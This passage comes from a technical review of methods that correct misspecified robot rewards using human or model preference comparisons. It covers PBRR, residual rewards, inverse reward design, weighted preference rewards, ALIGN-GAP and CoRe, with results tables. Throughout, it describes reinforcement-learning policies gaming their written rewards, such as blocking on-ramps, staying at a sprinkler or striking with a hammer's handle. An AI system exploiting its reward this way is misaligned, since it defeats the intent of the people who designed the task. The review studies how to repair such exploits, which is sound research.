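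The choice matters because it can change what the next policy does, though nobody has yet compared the resulting behaviour. Suppose the written reward gives 8 to a full swing with the head, which the person would like best. After the even split, the taps score 9, so the next policy copies the taps. If the correction only lowers the strike's score, the swing scores highest and the next policy tries it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues saw the first outcome in the tomato grid when they used the usual loss alone. The correction raised the reward for the three plants that the reference policy visited, and later policies went to those plants and neglected the others.

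The PBRR paper also constructs a case in which the saving in comparisons is large. A robot has *n* options, the written reward ranks the best one second, and the top-ranked option is an exploit that loses to the reference policy. PBRR needs one comparison to find the best option, while a method that compares random pairs needs *n*/2 on average before it tests the exploit.

This strategy relies on the written reward being too generous. If it gave the full swing only 5, and gave 8 to a mediocre stroke that still beat the taps, the policy would settle on the mediocre stroke. The judge would prefer that stroke to the taps, but the written reward would already rank them that way, so nothing would prompt a further correction. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give an equivalent example to show how the method can fail to reach the best policy.

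The penalties weaken as agreed pairs accumulate, because the program divides both weights, which start at 10, by the number of such pairs. The 0.1 in the table corresponds to 100 agreed pairs. The penalties also apply to the total correction over a run, so a positive correction at one step can offset a negative one at another and avoid the penalty.

### The test problems

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues took three of their four environments from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They took the fourth, the tomato grid, from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) and rearranged its plants to make the task harder.

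| Task | Written reward | Resulting exploit | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | Average speed of all vehicles | Cars block the on-ramp | Imitates a few runs of a driver model | 361 |
| Pandemic response | Health and the economy, without the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdown even when few people are infected | Imitates a mix of real government strategies | 6,241 |
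| Insulin dosing | Mainly the cost of insulin and hospital visits | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health | Imitates a few runs of a standard controller | 1,521 |
| Tomato grid | Plants that look watered | Robot stays at the sprinkler | Waters only a few of the plants | 361 |

None of these is a robot arm or a legged robot. Traffic control is the closest, since its policy sends continuous commands to a group of moving vehicles.

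A program labelled every comparison by sampling from Bradley-Terry probabilities based on the true reward. It compared whole runs of 100 to 300 steps in every task except insulin. Insulin runs last 5,760 steps, too long for the available memory, so the program cut them into segments of 1,920 steps. It also discounted rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step. At that rate, roughly the first 460 steps carry 99% of the weight, so a label comparing two insulin segments barely reflects their last three-quarters, which a doctor comparing the same records would be unlikely to ignore.

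### Results against other methods

The main results are averages over three random seeds, scaled so that the reference policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 1. After two rounds of comparisons, PBRR was well ahead of every other method in three of the four tasks. In traffic control, it was level with a method that learned the whole reward from scratch. By the end of each experiment, PBRR matched or beat every other method, and its policies outperformed the reference policy in all four tasks.

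Two rounds required 722 comparisons in the tomato grid and in traffic control, but 12,482 in pandemic response. At the pace of Ding and colleagues' judges, who compared short clips, 722 comparisons would take two to four hours and 12,482 would take 35 to 69 hours. PBRR needs fewer comparisons than its competitors, but it can still need too many for human judges.

Three seeds are few for methods this erratic, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran six more for PBRR and the four methods that learn from comparisons, mostly over fewer rounds. No alternative did significantly better than PBRR after the first round of comparisons. PBRR significantly outperformed each of them in at least one round in every task except traffic control. The evidence for PBRR is therefore weakest in traffic control, the task that most resembles robotics.

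Learning from scratch was unstable. In the tomato grid, the reward learned from 1,800 comparisons gave credit every time the robot entered a cell with a plant, although the true reward counts only the first visit. The resulting policy stayed at a single plant. More comparisons did not reliably help, because small changes in the learned reward produced large changes in behaviour. An engineer who can't measure the true reward would not know at which round to stop.

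Another group of baselines kept the policy close to the reference policy during training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave these methods an advantage by using the true reward to choose how to measure closeness and how strongly to enforce it, but PBRR still did better. A policy kept close to a poor reference cannot improve much, and weakening the constraint lets it return to the exploit.

The experiments also used the true reward to choose learning rates and network sizes for PBRR and its competitors. The tuning runs fitted rewards to comparisons between the reference policy and policies trained on the written and true rewards. An engineer would not have a policy trained on the true reward. These comparisons are also more like the ones PBRR collects than the ones collected by methods that compare a policy with itself.

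### How closely the residual baseline follows the original

The residual reward model did poorly in these experiments, although it had worked well on simulated robot arms. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect this is because Cao and colleagues' written rewards led to meaningful progress on the task, while the written rewards in these four tasks did not. That is plausible, but the baseline also differs from the original method.

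Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' baseline keeps the fixed base reward, cross-entropy loss, ensemble of three networks and tanh bound on the correction from Cao and colleagues' method. They name the training algorithm as the main difference, since they use PPO and Cao and colleagues mostly used soft actor-critic. They do not mention normalising the base reward or feeding its value to the residual network, both of which Cao and colleagues did. Cao and colleagues also collected small batches of comparisons between short clips while the policy trained. The baseline compares much longer segments in batches of hundreds or thousands, and trains a new policy from scratch after each batch.

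The missing normalisation could matter most, because a bounded correction cannot reverse a large difference in the base reward. The paper describes no such bound for PBRR's own correction, so part of PBRR's lead may come from being able to make large corrections. The failure in the tomato grid is harder to explain this way, because the judge has little chance to reject heading for the sprinkler when every run does it.

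The paper is also unclear about which runs the residual baseline compares. According to the main text, they come from the current policy, but the appendix describes the baseline as identical to the learning-from-scratch method except for the correction, and that method also uses runs from the reference policy. The comparison is good evidence that a plain additive correction can fail when the policy exploits the written reward, but it doesn't measure how well Cao and colleagues' full method would have done.

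### Removing parts and changing conditions

When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept the reference policy but removed both penalties from the loss, performance became less stable and lower on average in all four tasks. With PBRR's loss, the residual baseline reached PBRR's level only in traffic control. In the other three tasks, then, both the choice of comparisons and the loss contributed to PBRR's performance.

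The two penalties are partly interchangeable. Removing either one did no harm in the tomato grid or in traffic control. The penalty on agreed pairs mattered more in pandemic response, and the penalty on preferred runs mattered more in insulin dosing.

PBRR tolerated some written rewards that were too harsh. In the tomato grid, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues made the written reward penalise visits to three of the nine plants. PBRR still came close to the best possible score, but it needed more comparisons. In traffic control, they removed the term that rewards speed, and one round of comparisons repaired the result. But when they replaced the written reward with a randomly initialised network, PBRR did not recover in the tomato grid. They suggest learning from scratch if no informative reward is available.

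Noise in the preference labels also limits how well the repair works. In the tomato grid, making the labels 10% more random made no difference, but doubling their randomness reduced performance. At that level, a pair that the judge would have labelled correctly 90% of the time was labelled correctly only 75% of the time.

A repaired reward might still contain exploits that the policy has not found. To check, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues took the finished rewards for three of the tasks and trained new policies on them for longer than during the repair. The new policies did well at the original training length. With further training, performance held steady or improved in traffic control and pandemic response but got worse in insulin dosing. The researchers recommend training a new policy for about as long as those used in the repair. This advice is awkward for an engineer who hopes to reuse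 the reward with a stronger learner.

### What the theory guarantees

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that the cumulative regret of a version of PBRR with an extra exploration rule grows no faster than √T over T rounds, apart from logarithmic factors. Cumulative regret is the total true return lost because the policies being compared are worse than the best one, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. An earlier algorithm for learning from comparisons has the same bound up to a constant.

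The proof assumes that a run's true return is a weighted sum of known features, that the judge's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the features and weights stay within known limits. It also assumes that the designer knows how actions change the state, although a second theorem drops this condition for problems with finitely many states and actions.

Under the exploration rule, the program keeps a list of the policies that could still be the best, given the answers so far. If the current policy or the reference policy drops off the list, or another pair would be much more informative, the judge compares the most informative pair instead. Computing this list is intractable with neural networks, so the main experiments omit the rule and always compare the current policy with the reference policy. The bound does not cover that version. Cumulative regret counts both compared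 policies, so a reference policy that is worse than the best one adds the same loss every round, and the total grows in proportion to T.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the full version on three random problems, each with six states and 729 possible policies. Regret grew more slowly than √T in the second half of the 50,000 training rounds, as the theorem allows. They had to use a much narrower margin of uncertainty than the theorem prescribes, because the program would never have eliminated a policy with the prescribed margin. The test supports the predicted growth rate but not the constants in the bound.

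A different theorem applies to the version without the exploration rule. It guarantees that if the policy is the same in two successive rounds, its true return is at least that of the reference policy. The argument is short:

1. Since the policy has not changed, the judge has already compared its runs with those of the reference policy, and the corrected reward fits the answers.
2. The policy is optimal for the corrected reward, so under that reward none of its runs is worse than any run of the reference policy.
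3. The corrected reward agrees with the judge on every pair, so the judge must also consider the policy's runs at least as good.

This holds only if the judge compares every possible run of one policy with every possible run of the other, without error, and the corrected reward matches every answer. The penalties must also shrink to zero, and all runs must start in the same state. The judge must decide by regret, defined below, rather than total reward.

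Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that this analysis covers the version they tested. It describes the same algorithm, but the experiments break several of its assumptions. The program compared a sample of runs and gave random labels based on summed reward. The theorem also doesn't establish whether the policy will ever stop changing. A randomly initialised reference policy worked well in practice, but a guarantee of doing no worse than such a policy is worth very little.

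### Judging by regret or by summed reward

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge a clip by how far it departs from the best possible behaviour, and not by its summed reward. They call this departure the clip's regret. Let V(s) be the most reward the robot could still collect from state s. If every action has a predictable result, then

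regret = V(start) − (reward during the clip + V(end))

In a task that costs 1 point per step until the robot reaches its goal, two clips start five steps from the goal, so V(start) is −5. Each clip lasts two steps. The robot ends three steps from the goal in the first clip and seven steps away in the second. Both clips earn −2, so a judge would be indifferent under the summed-reward model. The first has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the second has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The judge therefore picks the first with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−4)), or about 0.98, under the regret model.

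When outcomes depend partly on luck, regret measures the quality of the decision rather than its outcome. Knox and colleagues imagine a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning some amount and losing 10. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10. A judge who adds up reward without error prefers the win to the safe option and the safe option to the loss, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so even unlimited answers of this kind can't show which action is better. By contrast, a judge who decides by regret prefers the gamble exactly when it is worth taking. Knox and colleagues prove more generally that unlimited comparisons by regret always identify the best policies, even when the answers contain no errors.

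An experiment tested which model describes people better, using 1,812 comparisons from 50 people recruited online. Participants first learned the rules of a game in which a delivery van crosses a 10 × 10 grid, with rewards expressed in dollars, and then compared short clips of the van. The regret model predicted their choices better than the summed-reward model, but neither predicted them well. The average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the summed-reward model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to geometric-mean probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the answers people gave.

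Rewards learned with the regret model also produced near-optimal policies more often when there were few comparisons. With larger sets, both models led to near-optimal policies. The participants had learned the reward explicitly and were judging a simple grid, which is quite different from watching a robot arm and sensing that something looks wrong.

If two runs start in the same state and both end where the task ends, their start and end values cancel, so the two models agree in a predictable environment. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues relied on this and compared whole runs, because calculating regret in their tasks would have taken too much computation. The argument doesn't apply to the insulin task, where the program compared thirds of runs. The researchers also acknowledge that people may not judge whole runs by regret, because the human evidence concerns short clips.

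A wrong model of how people judge clips can create a new exploit. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) considers judges who count both the reward earned during a clip and the value of its final state. A learner that assumes these judges only add up reward may give credit for reaching a promising state as if that were the goal. A hammering robot with this fault would hold the hammer above the nail and never strike. In the paper's own example, a robot must pass through a costly intermediate state to reach a large prize, and then wait a long time for another chance. The learned reward makes the intermediate state so attractive that the best policy under it stays there indefinitely, which is the worst possible result under the true reward.

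Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite this work to explain why the robot that learned from scratch stayed at one tomato plant. The behaviour is similar, but the cause must be different. Their scripted judge added up only the true reward and ignored future prospects, so the mistake came from how the network generalised.

### Treating the written reward as evidence of intent

Some methods allow for mistakes in a written reward without collecting any comparisons. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. They assume that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment:

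P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true return in the training environment)

The expectation is over the behaviour that the written reward produces there, and β represents the designer's competence. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible true reward.

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' main example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. The training maps contain no lava, so the written reward doesn't mention it. A reward that penalises lava would have led to the same behaviour on those maps, so the written reward is no evidence against a penalty. When the robot later meets lava, the rewards that fit the training maps assign it different values, and a cautious planner goes around it. The planner may maximise the worst-case reward, one of several options that *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023)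 lists. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, this approach did substantially better than following the written reward literally.

The same reasoning could help with the hammer. Suppose the engineer tested the formula only with hammers in a rack where the arm could reach only the handle. The arm always gripped the handle and struck with the head, so the tests would not show whether striking with the handle was acceptable. A cautious robot that found a hammer loose on the table would grip it by the handle, as it did in the tests.

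Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, extend the idea to several written rewards. The designer writes a reward for each environment that need not work in the others, and the algorithm infers a common reward that explains them all. In user studies, they tested this on a grid and on motion planning for a seven-jointed robot arm. The arm problem is closer to the hammering task than any of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' test problems.

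Inverse reward design assumes that the written reward worked in training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that their test problems violate this assumption, because the written rewards fail in the environments they were written for. This could cause errors in one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' approximations, which trains a robot on the written reward and then treats the robot's behaviour as an expert demonstration. In the traffic problem, it would treat a blocked on-ramp as an example of good driving.

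## Using comparisons to weigh or choose parts of an engineered reward

A written reward may describe the task correctly and still leave a person dissatisfied with how the robot does it. For example, someone in the next room may want the arm to hammer quietly. Comparisons can capture this preference in a separate reward that the robot optimises alongside the task reward. They can also set the parameters of an engineered reward, or choose among several rewards that a language model wrote as code. All three methods resemble adding a residual, but they rely on the engineered reward in different ways.

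### A preference reward beside the task reward

The simplest arrangement adds the two rewards with a fixed weight λ:

r = task reward + λ × preference reward

A residual reward model has almost the same formula, but it fits the sum to the judge's choices. Here the algorithm fits only the preference reward to those choices and adds the task reward afterwards, so the sum may not agree with the judge, and someone has to choose λ.

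Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, used this sum to train a simulated off-road robot to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Human annotators compared 350 pairs of clips and marked reasons for each choice, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". Both clips in a pair had the same start, goal and obstacles. A neural network learned to predict both the choices and the reasons. The team then froze the network, put its output and the task reward on a common scale, and trained the robot on their sum with λ at 0.1 or 0.2.

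With λ at 0.2, the robot reached the goal in 77.5% of runs, compared with 67.5% for the task reward alone, and its paths were about as long. The success rate depended heavily on how the network learned. It was 65.0% when the network learned from the choices alone, and adding a penalty on large or abruptly changing rewards raised it to 81.7%. Three annotators who compared runs without knowing which policy had produced them chose the version trained on choices alone 23% of the time and the version with the penalty 82% of the time.

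The engineer's task reward already penalised driving close to obstacles and jerky steering. Since the annotators' reasons included clearance and smoothness, the learned reward probably repeated part of the task reward and gave it more weight. Raising the weights of those two penalties might have had a similar effect, but Nayak and colleagues do not report trying it.

A reward learned from preferences can also guide a robot that plans its movements without reinforcement learning. *HALO* (2025) learns a navigation reward from people's answers to yes-or-no questions about images from the robot's camera, such as whether the robot can turn left. It uses the answers to rank possible actions and fits the reward with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to rankings. One version adds the learned reward as a cost term alongside a conventional planner's existing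 costs.

### How the weight decides which behaviour wins

Suppose the arm can drive the nail with fast, loud blows or with slower, quieter ones, using the hammer's head in both cases. Over an episode, the hammering formula gives the fast blows 24 and the quiet blows 20. A preference reward learned from the person in the next room gives them 2 and 7. If the preference reward has weight λ, the totals are 24 + 2λ and 20 + 7λ, so the arm learns to hammer quietly when λ is above 0.8 and fast when it is below.

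Both results are acceptable, and the right weight depends on how much the person values quiet. Choosing the weight becomes difficult when it also has to correct an error. Suppose striking with the handle earns 26 from the formula, because the arm saves time by not turning the hammer round, and −6 from the preference reward.

| Behaviour | Task reward | Preference reward | Total, λ = 0.2 | Total, λ = 0.5 | Total, λ = 1 |
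|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast blows with the head | 24 | 2 | 24.4 | **25.0** | 26.0 |
| Quiet blows with the head | 20 | 7 | 21.4 | 23.5 | **27.0** |
| Strike with the handle | 26 | −6 | **24.8** | 23.0 | 20.0 |

Each weight in the table produces a different winner. A person who wants fast blows with the head needs a weight λ between 0.25 and 0.8. If the preference reward for the handle strike were 0 instead of −6, no weight would work, because the fast blows would beat the handle strike only if λ were above 1, where the quiet blows would already beat both. A residual avoids this problem because it can lower the reward for handle strikes without changing the balance between speed and noise.

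Correcting an error in the task reward differs from adding a person's taste to it. When a taste is added, the task reward still measures something the person wants, and the weight represents how much of it they would give up to satisfy the taste. That trade-off makes no sense for reward the formula gives in error, because that reward is worth nothing to the person.

The comparisons do not determine the weight λ, because error-free answers fit a preference reward of any positive scale. If the learned preference reward were twice as large, the quiet blows would start to score higher than the fast ones at λ = 0.4 instead of 0.8. Putting both rewards on a common scale makes a given λ easier to interpret, but it does not show how much speed the person would give up for quiet.

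### Searching for trade-offs

An alternative is to find several good compromises and let the person choose. One behaviour dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The behaviours that no other behaviour dominates form the Pareto front. Fast blows and quiet blows both belong to it, since each is better than the other on one objective.

A weighted sum can miss part of this front. A medium swing that scored 22 on the task and 4 on the preference would be a reasonable compromise, and neither of the other two swings dominates it. But no weight selects it, because its weighted sum is higher than that of the fast blows only if λ is above 1, and higher than that of the quiet blows only if λ is below 0.67.

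Marta, Holk and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human Preferences with Baseline Objectives in Reinforcement Learning*, look for Pareto-optimal policies that include behaviour people prefer. They first train a policy on a baseline reward that an engineer designed. People then compare pairs of trajectories, and the algorithm fits a reward estimator to their answers and uses it to generate the Pareto-optimal policies. Starting from the baseline narrows the range of policies, so the method can save people's attention for questions where their answers matter most. Marta and colleagues used preferences from a user study to train a policy for social navigation, in which a robot moves among people.

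In a later thesis, *Towards safe, aligned, and efficient reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Marta (2025) argues that a single reward cannot capture most human goals. Most robot tasks also come with a predefined measure of success, such as reaching a waypoint. Separating this measure from people's other preferences is natural for navigation, because people want the robot to reach the waypoint whatever else they care about. The separation works less well when the task reward can be exploited. The handle strike has the highest task reward in the table, so no other behavior dominates it, and it would appear on the Pareto front as another legitimate compromise.

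Some researchers train one policy that takes the reward weights as an input, so that a user can change them without retraining it. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026) does this with objectives that include avoiding collisions, reaching the goal, speed and distance from people. According to the paper, the main difficulty is translating what users want into weights, since people do not express their preferences as numbers.

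Changing one weight can also alter behaviour the user wanted to keep. In *One Policy, Many Styles*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to walk with adjustable weights for energy use, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness. The task reward, for walking in a given direction at a given speed, kept a fixed weight. They compared adding the rewards together at the start of the training update with keeping them separate until later in the update.

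In one simulation framework, adding the rewards at the start nearly doubled task performance and made each style respond about twice as strongly to its own weight, but it also disturbed the other styles about two and a half times as much. In a second framework, the differences were much smaller, but adding the rewards at the start still disturbed the other styles most. A person who raises the weight on quiet hammering might therefore find that the arm also changes its grip or its path to the nail.

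### Shifting gradually from task to preference

A robot that already does its task well can lose that skill if its reward changes suddenly. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Online-to-Offline RL for Agent Alignment*, address this with a method called ALIGN-GAP, which changes the weights during training:

r = (1 − α) × task reward + α × preference reward

α rises from 0 at the beginning to 1 by the end. With the scores in the hammering table, the handle strike would win until α reached 0.2. Fast blows would then win until 0.44, and quiet blows after that.

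ALIGN-GAP pairs a segment of recorded human behaviour with a segment from the trained agent and always labels the human segment as preferred, so no judge has to compare clips. A transformer, a type of neural network suited to sequences, learns a reward from these pairs using the Bradley-Terry model. ALIGN-GAP then subtracts the score that the original policy's actions would have received in the same states. Where the agent already acted in the preferred way, its actions therefore receive close to no reward, and the reward concentrates on what the agent has yet to learn.

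Liu and colleagues tested the method on three simulated walking and running robots with four preferences each. The "human" recordings came from programs they had trained on the benchmark's own reward with altered weights, such as ten times the usual weight on moving forward. The method had only ten recorded episodes to learn from. It came closest to the program's behaviour, as measured by the reward that program was trained on, in 10 of the 12 cases.

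The gradual change was important. In the forward-motion test on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the program that supplied the recordings scored about 105 on the benchmark's reward. An agent that switched directly to the learned preference reward fell to around zero, while ALIGN-GAP finished within one point of the program's score. In a ranking of nine methods, ALIGN-GAP never placed higher than third without the gradual change, but it still came first or second in 8 of the 12 cases without the subtraction step.

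Since α ends at 1, the task reward eventually has no influence. This can remove errors in the task reward, such as credit for handle strikes, but it can also remove useful parts. If the person and the agent both drive the nail fully in, comparing their recordings gives no reason to reward driving the nail. The final reward could then favour the person's style of swinging without requiring the hammer to hit anything. The gradual schedule makes the new objective easier to learn but does not ensure that the objective includes the task.

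The preferences in these locomotion tests amount to different weights on three known terms: staying healthy, moving forward and limiting effort. Someone who knew this would need to learn only those three weights, whereas ALIGN-GAP trains a whole network. Several methods use comparisons to search for such weights directly.

### Setting the parameters of a designed gait

In *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning*, Clark, Hejna and Sadigh (2025) wanted to let people ask a four-legged robot to walk in a "happy" or "scared" way. They describe each way of walking with five numbers: a target speed, a target pitch (how far the body tilts up or down) and one number each for trotting, pacing and bounding. An engineered reward has a term for each number. The pitch term, for example, depends on the squared difference between the robot's pitch and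 the target.

The researchers train one policy in advance, across the whole range of these numbers. The policy takes the five numbers as an input, so the robot can change its gait immediately when they change. The procedure for a new request is then short:

1. The user describes the behaviour in words.
2. GPT-4, a language model, proposes several sets of five numbers. Its prompt includes examples that an expert has matched to descriptions.
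3. The robot performs each proposal, and the user ranks them.
4. The program adjusts the five numbers to fit the ranking, using the Bradley-Terry model and the cross-entropy loss.
5. The robot walks with the resulting numbers.

A simplified case shows why so few answers can be enough. Suppose only the target pitch is unknown, and the reward falls with the squared distance from it. The robot walks at steady pitches of 0, 10, 20 and 30 degrees, and the user ranks them 20, 10, 30, 0, from best to worst. The user prefers 20 to 10, so the target is above their midpoint, 15 degrees. The user also prefers 10 to 30, so the target is below 20, and one ranking of four clips has narrowed it to a 5-degree range.

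A ranking of four clips contains six pairwise comparisons. Clark and colleagues generate many more training examples by assuming that a user who prefers one clip to another also prefers every part of the first to every part of the second. This gives the optimiser more data but little new information, and the assumption can fail, since a robot might look cheerful only because of how its walk ends.

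The number of comparisons needed depends on how many things the user has to settle. *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (2023) presents algorithms that find a nearly optimal policy using a number of comparisons that grows only slightly faster than the number of objectives. By this measure, setting five numbers should take far fewer comparisons than training a neural network with thousands of weights.

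In simulation, Clark and colleagues had an expert choose the correct numbers for five emotions, and a program ranked the robot's clips accordingly. Learning from rankings of GPT-4's proposals gave an average squared error of 0.223, compared with 0.455 when the proposals were random and 0.821 when GPT-4 set the numbers without any ranking. With only four ranked clips, learning from random proposals was often worse than accepting GPT-4's answer, because four random gaits are unlikely to include anything close to what the user wants.

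Eleven people then compared videos of the resulting behaviours, although the rankings used to produce those behaviours had still come from the program. They preferred the combined method to its competitors 76% of the time and rated it 5.5 out of 7 on average for matching the emotion, compared with 4.4 for random proposals with rankings and 4.3 for GPT-4 alone.

In a second study, five people supplied all the feedback. Each described two behaviours, such as "nervous" or "playful", and ranked four candidates for each method that needed a ranking. They preferred the combined method in 77% of comparisons and rated it 5.5 out of 7. GPT-4 scored 3.9 alone and only 4.2 when people could describe what was wrong in further messages. The session took about 20 minutes. The study was small, with five people and ten behaviours, but it is one of the few tests in this area in which the people who gave the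 feedback also judged the result.

The second study also shows where comparisons can be more useful than words. Few people know the difference between pacing and trotting or can name the step frequency they want, but people can recognise a walk that looks nervous. The engineer has already identified the relevant quantities, so the user only has to find the values they prefer.

The method can adjust only those quantities, so a user who wants the robot to look nervous by glancing from side to side cannot get this through speed, pitch and gait. Clark and colleagues also expect the method to need more answers as the list of numbers grows, because both GPT-4's proposals and the fitting become less reliable.

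*Fast Adaptation of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Navigation Skills to Human Preference* (2020) applies a similar approach to navigation. It first trains an agent whose behaviour depends on a set of parameters, then uses human preferences to find good values at test time, with Bayesian deep learning representing the uncertainty about those values. The researchers found that the best parameters varied with the environment and the measure of performance, so an engineer could not choose one set of values for every building.

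### Choosing among rewards written as code

A language model can write a whole reward function as a short program, and can produce several with little effort. Comparisons can then help to choose among them. This allows larger changes than tuning a fixed list of numbers, because a new program may measure something the previous one did not. In the hammer example, a new program could calculate where the head is from the hammer's position and orientation, and reward bringing the head to the nail.

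Clark and colleagues describe in-context preference learning, in which a language model proposes candidate reward functions and human users evaluate them. The evaluated candidates then go into the model's next prompt as examples, so users' opinions influence what the model writes next without any gradient descent on the reward.

Ni and colleagues' method, CoRe, combines code selection with a learned image-based reward and replaces the human judge with a vision-language model. The code selection follows Eureka, an earlier method in which a language model writes several rewards, a robot trains on each, and the reward that leads to the most task completion goes forward to the next round. Ni and colleagues point out that this criterion can select the wrong reward for hammering. A reward that gives most of its weight to driving in the nail gets the nail in fastest, but the robot may use the hammer's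 handle to do it.

CoRe instead chooses the program that agrees with the most stored comparisons. A program agrees with a comparison when its reward, summed over each clip, is higher for the preferred clip.

Suppose three of ten labelled pairs contrast a handle strike with a proper blow. A program that mainly rewards the depth of the nail might get those three wrong and match the other seven labels. Another that locates the hammer's head might match nine, and CoRe would choose it. This check takes almost no time because the robot does not have to train on either program. It also doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards, which caused trouble for the bounded residual.

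The language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes four candidate reward programs in each of five rounds. There are no labels before training, so the first choice depends on task completion. Later rounds take place every 25,000 training steps, and the language model receives the current best program and information about how the policy performed with it. The labels affect only which candidate is chosen. If none of the four programs accounts for the hammer's orientation, the best-scoring one won't either, and the labels contain no explanation of what is missing.

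### The image-based half of CoRe

The second half of CoRe is a neural network that computes a reward from camera images. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a vision-language model, supplies the labels. It receives a description of the task, images of the start and the goal, and two short videos, then either chooses the better video or makes no choice. CoRe collects 20 labels every 4,000 steps, up to 500 for each Meta-World task, so all the labels come from the first fifth of training.

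Gemini also estimates how far each frame has progressed towards the goal. A term in the network's loss pulls the distribution of its rewards within a clip towards these estimates. This helps because a comparison shows which clip is better but not which moment made it better. Used alone, the image-based reward averaged 59% success on the Meta-World tasks with the estimates and 42% without them.

CoRe limits the code reward and the image reward to between −0.5 and 0.5 each and adds them. Ni and colleagues call the image reward a residual, but their equations fit it to the labels without including the code reward in the comparison. Going by those equations, the network learns a complete reward from images, and CoRe is closer to an equally weighted sum than to Cao and colleagues' residual reward models. The two rewards can still compensate for each other's weaknesses, but neither is fitted specifically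 to the other's errors.

### What each half contributes

Ni and colleagues tested the parts separately on seven Meta-World tasks. The table gives final success rates in percent, averaged over three runs. The last column is for a robot trained on the benchmark's own dense reward, which engineers wrote to give detailed guidance at every step.

| Task | Code before selection by labels | Code after four rounds of selection | Images alone | Both (CoRe) | Benchmark's dense reward |
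|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soccer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Sweep-into | 36.0 | 93.3 | 94.0 | 97.3 | 98.0 |
| Drawer-open | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Button-press | 17.3 | 59.3 | 8.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Dial-turn | 34.7 | 89.0 | 36.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Hammer | 34.4 | 54.0 | 49.3 | 98.0 | 97.3 |
| Peg-insert | 50.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Average | 53.2 | 83.4 | 59.0 | 99.0 | 99.3 |

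Code alone reached about 83% success, images alone 59%, and the two combined 99.0%, almost the same as the engineers' 99.3%. Combining them helped most on button-press and hammer. On button-press, the images were almost useless alone, but adding them to the code raised success from 59% to 100%.

The 83% for code alone includes a contribution from comparisons, because CoRe used the labels to select the programs. Before that selection, the average was 53%. The language model also rewrote the code in each round with new information about the policy, so the 30-point rise is not due to the labels alone. Eureka is a rough check because it used the same number of rounds and candidates but selected by task completion. It averaged 75.5%, about eight points lower than selecting by preference, although it also had access to the environment's full code, which CoRe did not need. With three runs per task,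 one failed run can lower a task's average by 33 points, so an eight-point difference across seven tasks is uncertain.

Images were more useful for soft materials. On three tasks with cloth, rope and water, the image reward alone did better than the selected code, and combining them did best. It is easier to write code that computes the distance from a peg to a hole than code that measures how well a cloth is folded. Compared with the benchmark's dense reward, CoRe did better at straightening a rope, slightly worse at folding a cloth and clearly worse at moving a glass of water without spilling.

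CoRe used 500 labels per Meta-World task. Of three other methods that get feedback from vision-language models, two used about 5,000 and the third used 21,000. A full training run took just over two hours and cost an average of $0.37 in model fees, so the number of labels matters much less than it does with human judges.

### The accuracy of the labels

Gemini's labels were often wrong or missing. Ni and colleagues counted a label as correct if it favoured the video that showed more of the task completed. By that standard, 51.5% of the video labels were correct, 15.0% were incorrect and 33.5% gave no preference. Of the video labels that gave a preference, about 23% were wrong. When Gemini compared single images instead of videos, only 41.6% of its labels were correct.

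That error rate is more than twice the 10% that severely reduced success in Cao and colleagues' button-press experiment. One reason CoRe tolerates it may be that mistakes do less damage when labels only choose among programs. Suppose one program would agree with 90% of perfect labels and another with 70%. If 23% of the labels flip at random, the expected agreement falls to about 72% and 61%. The better program still ranks first, although it takes more labels to be sure of the difference. The errors may also fall mainly on close pairs, where a wrong answer does less harm.

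Systematic errors would be more serious. If Gemini regularly favoured the deeper nail regardless of how the robot had driven it, collecting more labels would only increase confidence in the wrong program. The accuracy test could not detect this bias because it measures agreement with task completion. A label ranking an effective handle strike above a slower blow with the head would count as correct.

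The videos also limited what Gemini could judge. In Meta-World, CoRe reduces each 20-step clip to three frames. Ni and colleagues also made the robot arm transparent to focus Gemini on the objects. Gemini could see the hammer and the nail but not how the gripper held the hammer, and it could hardly assess smoothness from three frames. People often want to comment on a robot's grip and smoothness.

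CoRe shows that a model's comparisons can improve a reward, but it provides little evidence about human preferences because no person supplied a label. Ni and colleagues describe the resulting policies as aligned with human intent, but they mainly measured success rates and benchmark scores.

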